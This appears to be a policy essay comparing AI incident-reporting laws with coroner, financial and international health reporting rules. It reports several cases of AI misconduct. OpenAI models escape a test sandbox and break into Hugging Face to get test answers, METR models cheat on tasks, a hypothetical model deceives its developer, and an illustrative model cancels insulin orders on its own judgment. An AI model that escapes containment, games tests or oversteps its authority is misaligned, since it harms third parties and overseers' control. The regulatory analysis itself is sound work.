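Article 55(1)(c) of the Act places a separate duty on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the models that the American laws call frontier models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the central requirement to track and record serious incidents and to report relevant information about them, including possible remedies, "without undue delay". The report goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Article sets no deadline in days. The Commission has published a template for these reports and has said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

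Article 55 relies on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which lawmakers wrote for AI systems. The Act treats a model as a component and a system as the finished thing that people use. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the original proposal covered only systems, and that lawmakers added the rules on models after ChatGPT's release without adapting the definition.

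This leaves a gap for cyberattacks. LawAI observes that "property" seems to mean physical objects, at least where the Act deals with systems. If a model breaks into a company's servers and copies its data without physical damage, the break-in may fit none of the four results. The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that count "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to the model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI and others, has similar wording. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about one such attack, in which its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. LawAI also considers it unsettled whether near misses count and how far the duty covers models that a company uses only internally.

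### The triggers side by side

The table sorts the triggers in these laws and on the two coroner lists by the four kinds introduced earlier.

| Rule | Named outcome | Named circumstance | Unknown-cause trigger | Residual entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registrars' list, until September 2024 | The death itself | No doctor in the last illness; no proper certificate, or no recent sighting by the doctor who signed it; death during an operation or under anaesthetic; industrial disease or poisoning; violence, neglect, abortion or suspicious circumstances | Yes | Yes: "unnatural" deaths |
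| Doctors' list, now in force | The death itself | Nine groups of named causes, such as self-harm and medical treatment; state detention; no attending practitioner, or none available; unknown identity | Yes | Yes: any other unnatural death |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Death or bodily injury from interference with weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk | Deception of the developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No | No |
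| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious harm to property or the environment | Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | No, though a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | As for Article 73 | As for Article 73, plus serious cybersecurity breaches on the Commission's non-binding interpretation | No | No |

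The Act treats an infringement of fundamental rights as a result, like death or damage. But the infringement is listed in the column for circumstances because a company can breach the obligations that protect those rights without injuring anyone. For example, a lender's software might unlawfully turn down applicants of one ethnic group.

Each of the American outcome triggers also requires a particular cause. A nursery rule of that type would tell staff to phone if a child breaks a bone by falling off the climbing frame. Staff who found a child with a broken arm at the other end of the garden would first have to work out how it happened. Similarly, a developer has to connect an injury to a model's misbehaviour before the duty to report arises, unless the model misbehaved by deception, which is enough on its own.

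None of the five duties has an unknown-cause trigger. Suppose valves open at a chemical plant where a frontier model helps to run the controls, and three workers are burned. The logs are incomplete, and nobody can tell whether the model, an operator or an intruder opened the valves. The American laws require no report until somebody has grounds to believe that the developer or user lost control of the model. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk control system must report if a link to its system is reasonably likely, and it may decide that one explanation out of three is not likely enough. If the plant is in England and one of the workers dies, a doctor who suspects that an injury caused the death must notify the coroner, even without knowing who or what opened the valves.

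The American requirements reflect the same assumption, because a report must include the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident. Doctors must also tell the coroner which circumstance on their list applies, but one of the listed circumstances is that the cause of death is unknown.

None of the five duties includes a catch-all category. Both definitions introduce their items with "any of the following" and list only four. The European item on fundamental rights comes closest, since it refers to a whole body of law that the drafters did not spell out, and it could cover kinds of discrimination or surveillance that nobody foresaw. But it covers only breaches of legal obligations, so it excludes disturbing new model behavior that doesn't breach one.

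California may change its list. Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover loss-of-control incidents like the one at Hugging Face. In response, LawAI has proposed amendments. One would require developers to report near misses and would add a residual entry for any other incident that, in the developer's own opinion, bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. Another would let the Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation.

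### A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot

Suppose a man of 26 talks to a general-purpose chatbot most nights for four months. He often writes that he wants to die. The chatbot sometimes urges him to call a helpline and sometimes agrees that his situation is hopeless. He takes his own life, and his sister finds the conversations on his phone and sends them to the developer. Suppose also that the chatbot's model meets the size threshold in every law that has one, and that the same death occurs in each of the places discussed above.

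In California the developer would probably not have to report the death. Nobody interfered with the model's weights, and the model did not deceive its developer. One death is well below the thresholds for a catastrophic risk, and the conversations do not resemble any of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. If the same chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, the total would pass the threshold of 50 deaths, but the deaths would have to arise from "a single incident". The sister's lawyer might have a stronger argument for loss of control if the developer had trained the model never to encourage suicide and it did so anyway. But the phrase more naturally describes a model that its developer can no longer direct or shut down, and this one was answering messages on the company's own service.

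The 24-hour rule would not apply, even if the developer feared for other users having similar conversations, because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The sister could report the death through the public channel, but she would have to explain why it qualifies, and the Office of Emergency Services could decide not to review her report.

The answer would be the same in New York and Illinois once their laws take effect, because they use the same definition. Separate laws on companion chatbots may impose other duties. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) lists California and New York among the states that enacted such laws in 2025, and reports that another 14 states passed the same or similar laws in 2026.

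In the European Union, Article 73 would probably not apply, even though the definition of a serious incident includes death. A general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system. If the company had sold it as a medical device for treating depression, it could be high-risk, but the death would then fall under the rules on medical devices. Article 73 would require a report only if the chatbot were high-risk for some other reason and no equivalent reporting law applied. The provider would then have to report the death as soon as it suspected a causal link to the chatbot, and no later than 10 days after becoming aware of the incident.

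Article 55 is the most likely of the five duties to cover this death. It has no high-risk requirement, and the definition includes incidents that lead indirectly to a death. If the provider accepts that the conversations contributed, it should report to the AI Office without undue delay. However, Article 55 does not mention suspicion or a reasonable likelihood, and suicide rarely has a single cause. The provider could point to the man's depression, his debts or the helpline messages, and conclude that nobody has shown its model led to his death. It might also never have heard about him if his sister had not written.

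In England, a doctor who suspects that the death was self-inflicted would have to notify the coroner, whatever part the chatbot played, because self-harm is on the doctors' list. The doctor does not need to have seen the conversations, or even to know that the man used a chatbot. If his sister finds the conversations a month later, she can take them to the coroner, who will already have the case.

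## The case for a closed list with high thresholds

Supporters of narrow reporting laws can accept that American developers would probably not have to report the chatbot suicide. They think the law should list a few grave events and set a high harm threshold, and that voluntary disclosure and other laws can deal with the rest.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53 by telling the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, also favors a narrower scope for a proposed national database of AI incidents. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), he calls for "a more focused approach on critical incidents involving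 very specific capabilities". The software industry body BSA (2025) has asked the European Commission to be proportionate in deciding what counts as a serious incident.

### Fair notice

A large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident in California risks a penalty of up to $1 million, so it needs to know in advance which events count. Otherwise, it may not learn what the rule means until the Attorney General sues. It also has to turn the rule into instructions for its staff. An engineer can find out whether anyone was hurt, but may not know whether an unusual event matters to public safety. DLA Piper describes the same difficulty in Europe, where vague terms in the AI Act confuse companies that are trying to set up reporting procedures.

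The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations ask for a "brightline threshold" in the bill's whistleblower protections. They argue that researchers try new things in new settings and may disagree significantly about which actions constitute a risk. This reasoning applies equally to incident reports.

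A closed list can be unclear too. SB 53's list is short, but one item depends on the undefined phrase "loss of control". At a hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), John Lindsay of OpenAI told legislators that the phrase has technical and legal meanings, and that the company considers several factors, including whether humans could contain what the model did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed the bill, said that a loss of control would need to threaten 50 people or a billion dollars. The item requires only one death or bodily injury. She seems to have confused it with the definition of catastrophic risk, and a compliance officer could make the same mistake.

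Regulators can also give notice by publishing examples instead of closing the list. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does this for "serious harm to a person's health". According to DLA Piper, its examples include conditions that cause or prolong a hospital stay, and even temporary impairment of a bodily function.

Another reply is to penalise only companies that withhold reports in bad faith. SB 53 already makes a similar exception for false statements about catastrophic risk, which do not break the law if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such exception for failures to report. Adding one would protect a developer that honestly misjudged whether an event fell under a residual entry. The trade associations asked for a related protection, which would give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing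 a penalty.

Fair notice is therefore a good argument against fining honest mistakes, but a weaker one against a residual entry. Protecting honest mistakes would make enforcement harder, because the state would have to prove what a company believed. With a closed list of plain facts, the state would only have to prove that the event happened and that it received no report.

### Thresholds in numbers

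Numerical thresholds are the most obvious way to make a reporting duty clear. The EU uses them for banks, insurers and other financial firms, which must report "major" computer system failures under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds. An incident is normally major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of the six tests in the slightly simplified table below.

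| What the firm assesses | When the incident meets the test |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | It affects more than 10% of the clients using the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of an average day's transactions |
| Duration | It lasts more than 24 hours, or a service that supports critical functions is down for more than 2 hours |
| Cost | It costs the firm more than €100,000, or probably will |
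| Geography | It has an impact in two or more EU countries |
| Data | It compromises data in a way that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Reputation | The media report it, different clients complain repeatedly, or the firm is likely to breach regulatory requirements or lose important business |

Suppose a bank's payment app has 2 million users, and a fault locks out 150,000 of them for three hours. The bank has to report the fault because it affected more than 100,000 people, though only 7.5% of users, and lasted more than two hours. If engineers had fixed it in 90 minutes, it would have met only the test for clients, and the bank would not have had to report it unless it met another test, perhaps because a newspaper covered the outage.

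The bank can work all this out without knowing what caused the incident. It can use estimates where it lacks exact figures, and it gives the root cause only in its final report. SB 53, by contrast, makes most injuries reportable only if they have a particular cause. DORA is a better model for a closed list in this respect, because a firm can recognise a reportable event from its effects.

However, the Commission did not think that numbers were enough. It explains in the regulation's preamble that many of the criteria may miss a break-in, even though a break-in can have serious consequences that nobody sees at first. A successful malicious intrusion into critical systems is therefore reportable if it may lead to data losses, even if it does not meet a second test. Most firms must also add together smaller failures that recur within six months and have the same apparent cause. By the same reasoning,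 an AI law would require a report when someone steals a model's weights, even if nobody has been injured yet.

The first year of reports suggests that numerical thresholds do not reliably limit reporting to grave events. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none, and firms reported no cost or less than €1,000 for about half. Percentage thresholds may be part of the reason, since 10% of a small firm's clients might be only a few hundred people. The authorities suggest that firms often caught problems early and contained them. They also found that reporting practices still differed between sectors and countries, which they attribute to the rules being new.

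Numerical thresholds work well for AI failures that resemble a bank outage, such as a widely used model going down or giving thousands of customers wrong answers. They are much less useful when a model deceives its developer, because there may be no affected customers to count.

### What a small agency can handle

A small office that has to read hundreds of trivial reports could miss a grave one. Thierer warns in Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome for companies and lead to the collection of unnecessary information. He says disclosure mandates can backfire and "just ultimately not produce information that's all that useful".

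How much this matters depends on how many companies have to report. DORA covers many firms, and the European Supervisory Authorities found that banks and other credit institutions averaged 0.57 major incidents each in 2025. If ten frontier developers reported at that rate, California would receive about six reports a year. An open-ended duty would bring in more, and AI developers may well have more incidents than banks, but even at fifty times the banks' rate, the office would receive less than one report a day. The argument is stronger against a broad version of Article 73, which binds the providers of every high-risk system in the EU.

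There is no sign yet that California has received too many reports. When Bauer-Kahan asked at the August hearing whether any had come in, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services gave no number. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the OpenAI incident had not met the threshold. According to the CalMatters transcript, he also acknowledged that the recent incidents had come to light through voluntary disclosure, not a legal duty to report.

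High thresholds can also leave an agency with only the least useful reports. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, the government learns little that it would not already know. They accept that capacity matters, but would give governments more staff and expertise, probably with help from outside auditors. For a law covering a handful of frontier developers, that seems better than shortening the list of triggers.

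### What each report costs

A serious incident keeps a company's engineers busy just when the report is due. The trade associations complained that SB 53's 15-day deadline makes no allowance for how long an investigation takes, since a company may not have all the facts by then. OpenAI's experience gives this complaint some support. It disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, and 20 days later Lindsay told the hearing that he could not yet give a definite legal classification because the investigation was still under way.

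But a company can report an event before it has classified it, if the law allows a brief first notice. DORA divides the work into three stages, which the European Supervisory Authorities describe as follows:

- an initial notification with limited information, within four hours of classifying the incident as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it;
- a more detailed report within 72 hours of the first;
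- a final report, including the root cause, no later than a month after the latest intermediate report.

Arnold and Llerena suggest an even lighter start for AI. Where a prompt report would interfere with fixing the problem, the law could require a simple notice, with details to follow once the company has resolved the incident or if officials request them. They also argue that a light report can have a broad trigger, while lawmakers keep narrower categories for more burdensome disclosures. This answers most of the complaint about time. SB 53 already requires only a short statement, so its high thresholds save companies very little paperwork.

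Duplicate reports are a harder problem to fix. DLA Piper notes that a company using AI in an energy grid might have to notify different authorities about the same failure under the AI Act, the EU's cybersecurity rules and its rules on critical infrastructure. A shorter list would reduce the overlap, but so would a common form, without leaving any incidents out. BSA has asked the Commission to align the AI Act's duties with existing frameworks.

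Reports can also expose secrets. The trade associations warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. Those summaries are likely to reveal more than a few lines about an incident would. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests and requires officials who pass a report on to strongly consider any risk to trade secrets or cybersecurity. These protections are probably enough for a brief first notice. A detailed follow-up would be more attractive to a thief, and its safety would depend on how well the state protects its own systems.

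Lawsuits are harder to deal with. Thierer says that reporting could lead to litigation, and that the proposed database would then have little chance of adoption. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, the non-profit behind the proposal, replies in Bloomberg Government that a well-designed system reduces the risk. A company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and a record of learning from incidents is evidence that it did. This argument is persuasive for a company that fixed the problem. But if the company reported a flaw in March, and the flaw injured someone in June before the company had done anything about it, the record would help the person suing.

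An exemption from public-records requests does not by itself keep a report out of court. Lawmakers could limit the use of reports in civil claims, but that might deprive victims of useful evidence. Without such a limit, the fear of litigation still gives companies a real reason to resist a broad duty.

Thierer and Jeanmarie disagree less about the list than about lawsuits. Jeanmarie's harm threshold is far lower than SB 53's for catastrophic risk, but she would still make reporting mandatory only for high-consequence events, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary.

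### Passing a narrow law first

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed Wiener's less ambitious SB 53 a year later. Legislators had narrowed SB 53 to meet opposition. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that had actually caused harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, written before Newsom signed, reports that analysts thought the bill's chances were better because it required disclosure instead of prescribing how to build models.

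The other half of the argument is that lawmakers can widen a narrow law once it exists. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Snow said at the hearing that his office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. Two developments suggest this can work. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have called for a stronger SB 53 since the Hugging Face intrusion, and the governor's executive order has already started a review of the definition.

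It is less clear that the list of incidents needed to be so narrow for the bill to pass. In the part of his veto message that the committee quotes, Newsom objected to singling out the largest and most expensive models and did not mention incident reporting. Before later amendments narrowed SB 53, the Senate passed it 37–0 and the committee approved it 10–0. Those votes do not show that Newsom would have signed the broader version, and some in industry still opposed the bill.

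Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by roughly two years. They may be right, but Newsom vetoed it, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been no reporting duty.

"Designed to be updated" is also a generous description of the law, because its annual review leaves out the list of incidents. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with recommendations from the Department of Technology. New York and Illinois have copied the list, so a change in California will not widen the duty in those states. Arnold and Llerena would let agencies refine the reporting rules themselves, within limits, which would make the promise to widen the rules later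 easier to believe.

Political feasibility was a good reason to pass SB 53 in its narrow form, but it does not justify keeping the list narrow, because the argument depends on lawmakers widening the list later.

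## The case for an open-ended duty

Lawmakers can widen a reporting law by adding newly discovered kinds of failure to its list one at a time. Under an open-ended duty, companies would also have to report some events that nobody has thought to name. Lawmakers could write such a duty in at least three ways:

- An *extended list* keeps the named events and adds a residual entry and an unknown-cause trigger, as the coroner rules do.
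- A *general standard* makes a company report whatever would be most informative about risk, with named events as examples.
- *Rate monitoring* makes a company report when a harm that happens all the time becomes unusually frequent or severe.

### Reporting before anyone knows the cause

Arnold and Llerena start from the fact that AI companies know more about their technology than governments do. Companies may be reluctant to disclose bad news, and without it officials and the public cannot settle their disagreements about how risky AI is. If reports exist to close that gap in knowledge, it makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on facts that only an investigation can establish, since, as Arnold and Llerena write, "the purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information."

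While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the public could not answer afterwards, including how hard the environment was to escape, how strongly the prompts pushed the models towards cheating, and how long OpenAI took to notice. Without a report, outsiders can't tell how widely the lesson applies. It may be mostly about one company's security if the environment was badly built, but other developers who run such tests should worry too if it was well built and the models needed little pushing.

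Doctors refer unexplained deaths to the coroner for the same reason. But the argument only shows that not knowing the cause is a poor excuse for not reporting. Software does unexplained things every day, and the argument doesn't establish which of them are worth reporting.

### An extended list

The clause below is an illustration, not a quotation from any law or bill. Items (b) and (c) follow regulation 3(1)(b) and (c) of *The Notification of Deaths Regulations 2019* as closely as the subject allows.

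> A developer must notify the authority of an event that happens while its model is in use if:
>
> (a) the developer suspects that the event is of a kind on the list (theft of weights, loss of control and so on);
>
> (b) the developer suspects that the model behaved in an unexpected way that endangered people or property, but the event does not fall within (a); or
>
> (c) the event harmed or endangered people or property and the developer, despite taking reasonable steps to determine the cause, considers it unknown.

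The doctors' rules don't mention danger because they apply only after someone has died. An AI clause has to mention it, or (c) would cover every unexplained crash. The other main change is that "unexpected" replaces "unnatural" in (b).

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a frontier model to order its stock. Over a weekend, the model cancels every standing order for insulin. A pharmacist notices on Monday and borrows supplies from a hospital, so no patient misses a dose. The chain tells the developer, whose engineers find the cause by Wednesday. A manager had told the model to reduce waste, and insulin accounted for most of the cost of expired stock. Nobody had stolen the model's weights, the model had not deceived anyone, and it restored the orders as soon as the pharmacist told it to. Nothing on the list applies, but the developer must report the event under (b) because it suspects that the model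 behaved unexpectedly and endangered patients.

If the weekend's logs are missing, the developer may investigate and still be unable to tell whether its model, an employee with the same login, or an intruder cancelled the orders. It must then report the event under (c), without having to decide that its model was probably responsible. It would not have to report anything if the cancelled orders were for something minor, such as paper bags.

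SB 53 would require no report in either version of the insulin case, since nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the model deceived its developer. LawAI's proposed residual entry might cover both, depending on how much the developer thought they mattered.

A company that would rather not report an incident can avoid the unknown-cause trigger by settling on the first harmless explanation it finds. A doctor could be tempted to do the same, but this matters less for deaths because a medical examiner checks the doctor's answer. Nobody routinely checks an AI company's explanation of its own failures. An AI law could require companies to record the events they decided not to report and their explanations, so that an inspector could check a sample.

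### A general standard

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on which information is most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks. They suggest information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in high-risk fields such as biology and cyberattacks, or demonstrates a failure of safety or security. They would also require companies to report model theft and loss of control even if no harm resulted. A company could not withhold a report merely because an event involved neither theft nor loss of control.

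This standard covers some events that the extended list does not. Suppose a model in an internal test designs a dangerous virus that the company's biologists thought was years beyond it. The illustrative clause would probably not apply, because nothing has malfunctioned and nobody outside the laboratory is in danger. Under Arnold and Llerena's standard, the company should report the result because it would change what officials think AI can do. Arnold and Llerena are particularly concerned about models that companies use internally, which may be more capable than the public versions and run with fewer safeguards.

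What counts as informative changes over time. Arnold and Llerena describe a case from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, in which a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. The first report of this behavior would be useful to an official, but the fiftieth would probably add little. This is partly why Arnold and Llerena want an agency to be able to refine the reporting rules, dropping events once people understand them well and adding others.

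A company has to guess what other people don't know. Its engineers may have seen a behaviour so often that it no longer interests them, while no official has ever heard of it. Or the company may prepare a careful report on something that three competitors have already reported in confidence. An agency that reads everyone's reports can judge much better what would be new, so the standard would probably work better as an instruction to the agency that writes the detailed rules than as a test for company staff.

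Arnold and Llerena would limit the reporting burden by giving companies more time to report incidents that do not need a rapid response. They also favour periodic reports on internal models, and would let companies anonymise and combine reports. For serious events, officials would have investigative powers to obtain details missing from a short report.

They also warn that if a duty to report arises only when a company assesses a risk, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has an incentive to assess less so that it can avoid reports. Any open-ended duty has some of this problem, because a company won't find surprising behaviour if it doesn't look for it. They would address this by setting minimum requirements.

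### Rate monitoring

Some harms have no single event to report. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls these "standing conditions", ongoing harms that are mild in most cases but spread across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. It cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. It also cites Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 had severe "disempowerment potential", which roughly means that the AI could undermine the user's judgement, but the proportion rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

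A duty based on single events handles this badly. If every such harm requires a report, the company is always reporting and the reports stop meaning anything. If none does, the authorities may never hear about a problem that affects hundreds of thousands of people. Gomez and colleagues borrow a solution from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate the matter when losses exceed a set tolerance. The trigger would be "an abnormal change in its rate, severity, or distribution", not the harm itself. They propose three steps, in this order:

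1. Agree on standard categories of harm. OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things, so nobody can compare or combine their figures.
2. Monitor those harms continuously. Present disclosures are one-off research findings.
3. Set tolerances. A company would report a sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase over a defined period, or a harm that crosses a fixed threshold.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and 0.07% of them, or 70,000 people, show signs of severe distress. The company doesn't have to report a rise of up to one tenth, to 0.077%. After an update, the rate reaches 0.08%, or 80,000 people. The company would have to report this rise even if it couldn't tell whether the update, exam season or something in the news caused it.

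If the chatbot instead grows to 150 million users and the rate stays at 0.07%, 105,000 people show signs of distress. That is 25,000 more than after the update, but nothing triggers a report because the rate has not changed. A fixed threshold for the number of people would trigger one. It would also help if the rate had been unacceptable from the start, since comparing against a baseline can make a bad rate look normal.

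Gomez and colleagues would also group incidents that share a root cause and happen within a set period, so that many small failures could together be serious enough to escalate. Their tests suggest that current laws tend to miss harms that build up gradually. But grouping by cause requires somebody to know the cause or have a good guess, and an open-ended duty is meant to avoid that requirement. The EU's rules for financial firms deal with this by grouping failures that have the same *apparent* cause, and an AI law would probably have to do the same.

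The proposal is less ready to use than the other two. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few recorded AI incidents to establish reliable baselines, and that frontier developers hold most of the data on how people use their systems. Companies would have to collect data for a long time and probably pool it. Rate monitoring is open-ended about causes but not about kinds of harm, because a company can only count harms that somebody has already put into a category. It would have missed the cancelled insulin orders unless one of the categories covered them.

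### How countries report outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which oblige countries to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization, are the closest precedent for replacing a short list with a broader duty. The 1969 version covered cholera, plague, yellow fever and smallpox, which was removed after its eradication. David Heymann of the think tank Chatham House, in a talk summarised in *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit*, says those rules were not particularly useful for the many new diseases emerging. Some countries also failed to report listed diseases because they feared sanctions that would hurt their economies. A longer list would have helped with new diseases but would not have removed that fear.

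*Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* says the main innovation of the 2005 revision was a shift from particular diseases to any event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern". Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. According to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, the regulations now count any medical condition that threatens or could threaten human health as a disease, whatever its origin.

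The revision did not abolish lists. When officials learn of an event, what they do next depends on which of these descriptions fits it:

- *A disease that they must always report.* There are four: smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). A single case is enough.
- *A disease that they must always assess.* These include cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. Officials must run the event through a set of questions, but they may not have to report it.
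- *Any other event of potential international concern.* Officials must put this through the same questions, even if they do not know its cause or source.

*Risk assessment*, a guide from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), sets out the four questions. Two invented outbreaks show how they work. In the first, a rural district has 40 cases of cholera in the rainy season, about as many as every year. In the second, twelve people in a port city develop severe pneumonia, three of them die, and tests for every known virus are negative.

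| Question | Seasonal cholera | Unexplained pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | No | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | No | Not yet clear |
| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade? | No | Not yet clear |
| Must the country notify WHO? | No | Yes |

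A country that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment. None of the questions is about the cause, so the country must report the pneumonia even though nobody has identified it. It does not have to report the cholera, which is a known and listed disease.

The always-report list follows the same reasoning as the questions. The Regulations treat any case of the four diseases as unusual or unexpected and say it may have a serious impact. That already answers yes to two of the questions, so officials don't need to assess the event. Gomez and colleagues draw on this list for their own immediate triggers: help with weapons of mass destruction, copying of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. They think it is right to act before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely,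 and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

The Regulations originally said that a country "may" keep WHO informed when its officials know too little to answer the questions. Amendments adopted in 2024, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), changed this to "should", which is stronger but still not "shall". They also added clusters of severe respiratory disease "of unknown or novel cause" as an example in the catch-all category. The category already covered such clusters, but after the coronavirus pandemic governments evidently wanted officials to have them in mind. The UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* reports that the UK has accepted the amendments.

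WHO generally may not tell other countries what a country has reported to it until WHO declares an emergency or another exception applies. This gives some protection to a country worried about its trade, and an AI company might want similar protection from its competitors.

Two differences make the health rules less useful as a model for AI. WHO cannot fine a country for misjudging one of the questions, so the vagueness of "unusual" is less risky for a country than it might be for a company under SB 53. The question about international spread would also need rewriting. Gomez and colleagues found that a continuous, global harm always meets tests based on its spread. For a model with users in a hundred countries, the answer would nearly always be yes, so one other yes would be enough to require a report.

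### What counts as unexpected

The word "unnatural" works well in the coroner rules because doctors know from long experience how diseases such as heart failure and pneumonia usually develop. They can therefore usually recognise a death that does not fit the Ministry of Justice's description of a natural disease running its course.

An AI model has no natural course, since training shapes its behaviour and the next version may behave differently. It is also unclear whose expectations should count. METR reported a few months before the Hugging Face intrusion that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, so one could argue that OpenAI should have expected cheating on a test. Arnold and Llerena find it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected its models to escape and carry out a sophisticated plan to get around their restrictions. Both views are reasonable, because whether the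 event was expected depends on whether one describes it as cheating or as a break-in at another company.

A test based on the developer's own expectations would also make it easier for developers to avoid reporting incidents they had warned about. If the developer of the pharmacy model had warned in its manual that the model sometimes cancels important orders, it could argue that the loss of the insulin orders was not unexpected and that (b) did not apply, even though the patients would have been in just as much danger. Gomez and colleagues considered and rejected novelty as a criterion for escalating incidents because it was not sufficient on its own. They look instead at patterns of related incidents and at what near misses reveal about a system's safeguards.

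The health rules reduce the problem in two ways. An unusual event is reportable only if the answer to another question is also yes. Countries must also be able to detect disease or death "above expected levels for the particular time and place", so officials usually have records to help them judge what is unusual. Forty cases of cholera are ordinary in one district and alarming in another, and officials can tell which because clinics have counted cases in previous years. AI developers could keep similar records, such as how often a model takes an action that nobody approved. But a new model would make some of those records obsolete, and a company might release several models in a year.

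Another option is to replace "unexpected" in the illustrative clause with "outside what the developer or user had authorised". That would be easier to check, since permissions and instructions are usually in writing. But the manager had told the pharmacy model to reduce waste and given it control of the orders, so cancelling the insulin was arguably authorised, and the clause would not cover it. "Unexpected" is vaguer, but it covers a model that does something dangerous while following its instructions.

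The unknown-cause trigger avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on what anyone expected, but the law would have to settle what counts as an explanation. Engineers can often establish what a model did but not why, so on a strict reading almost every AI failure would have an unknown cause. Doctors face a milder version of this problem. They can certify a heart attack without explaining why it happened on a particular day, because medicine has conventions about how far back an explanation must go. An AI law would need a similar convention, and could, for example, treat a cause as known once the company has identified who or what set off the event and why the safeguards did not stop it. That seems easier to write than a definition of expected behaviour, so the lack of a baseline is a much stronger objection to the residual entry than to the unknown-cause trigger.

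## Who should have to report

A duty to report unexplained events achieves little unless someone is responsible for noticing them. For deaths in England and Wales, doctors have that job, and registrars shared it until 2024. AI laws place the duty to report almost entirely on the companies that build the systems. A developer usually knows its model best but, like a doctor whose patient has just died, may also have the most to lose from a report.

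### Why the duty falls on doctors

Anyone may report a death to a coroner, but a doctor must, even if a relative or the police have already reported it. This is because the coroner still needs the details that the Notification of Deaths Regulations require a doctor to supply, according to the Ministry of Justice's draft guidance, which the Royal College of Pathologists' *Draft Guidance for registered medical practitioners on the Notification of Deaths Regulations* (2019) reproduces with comments.

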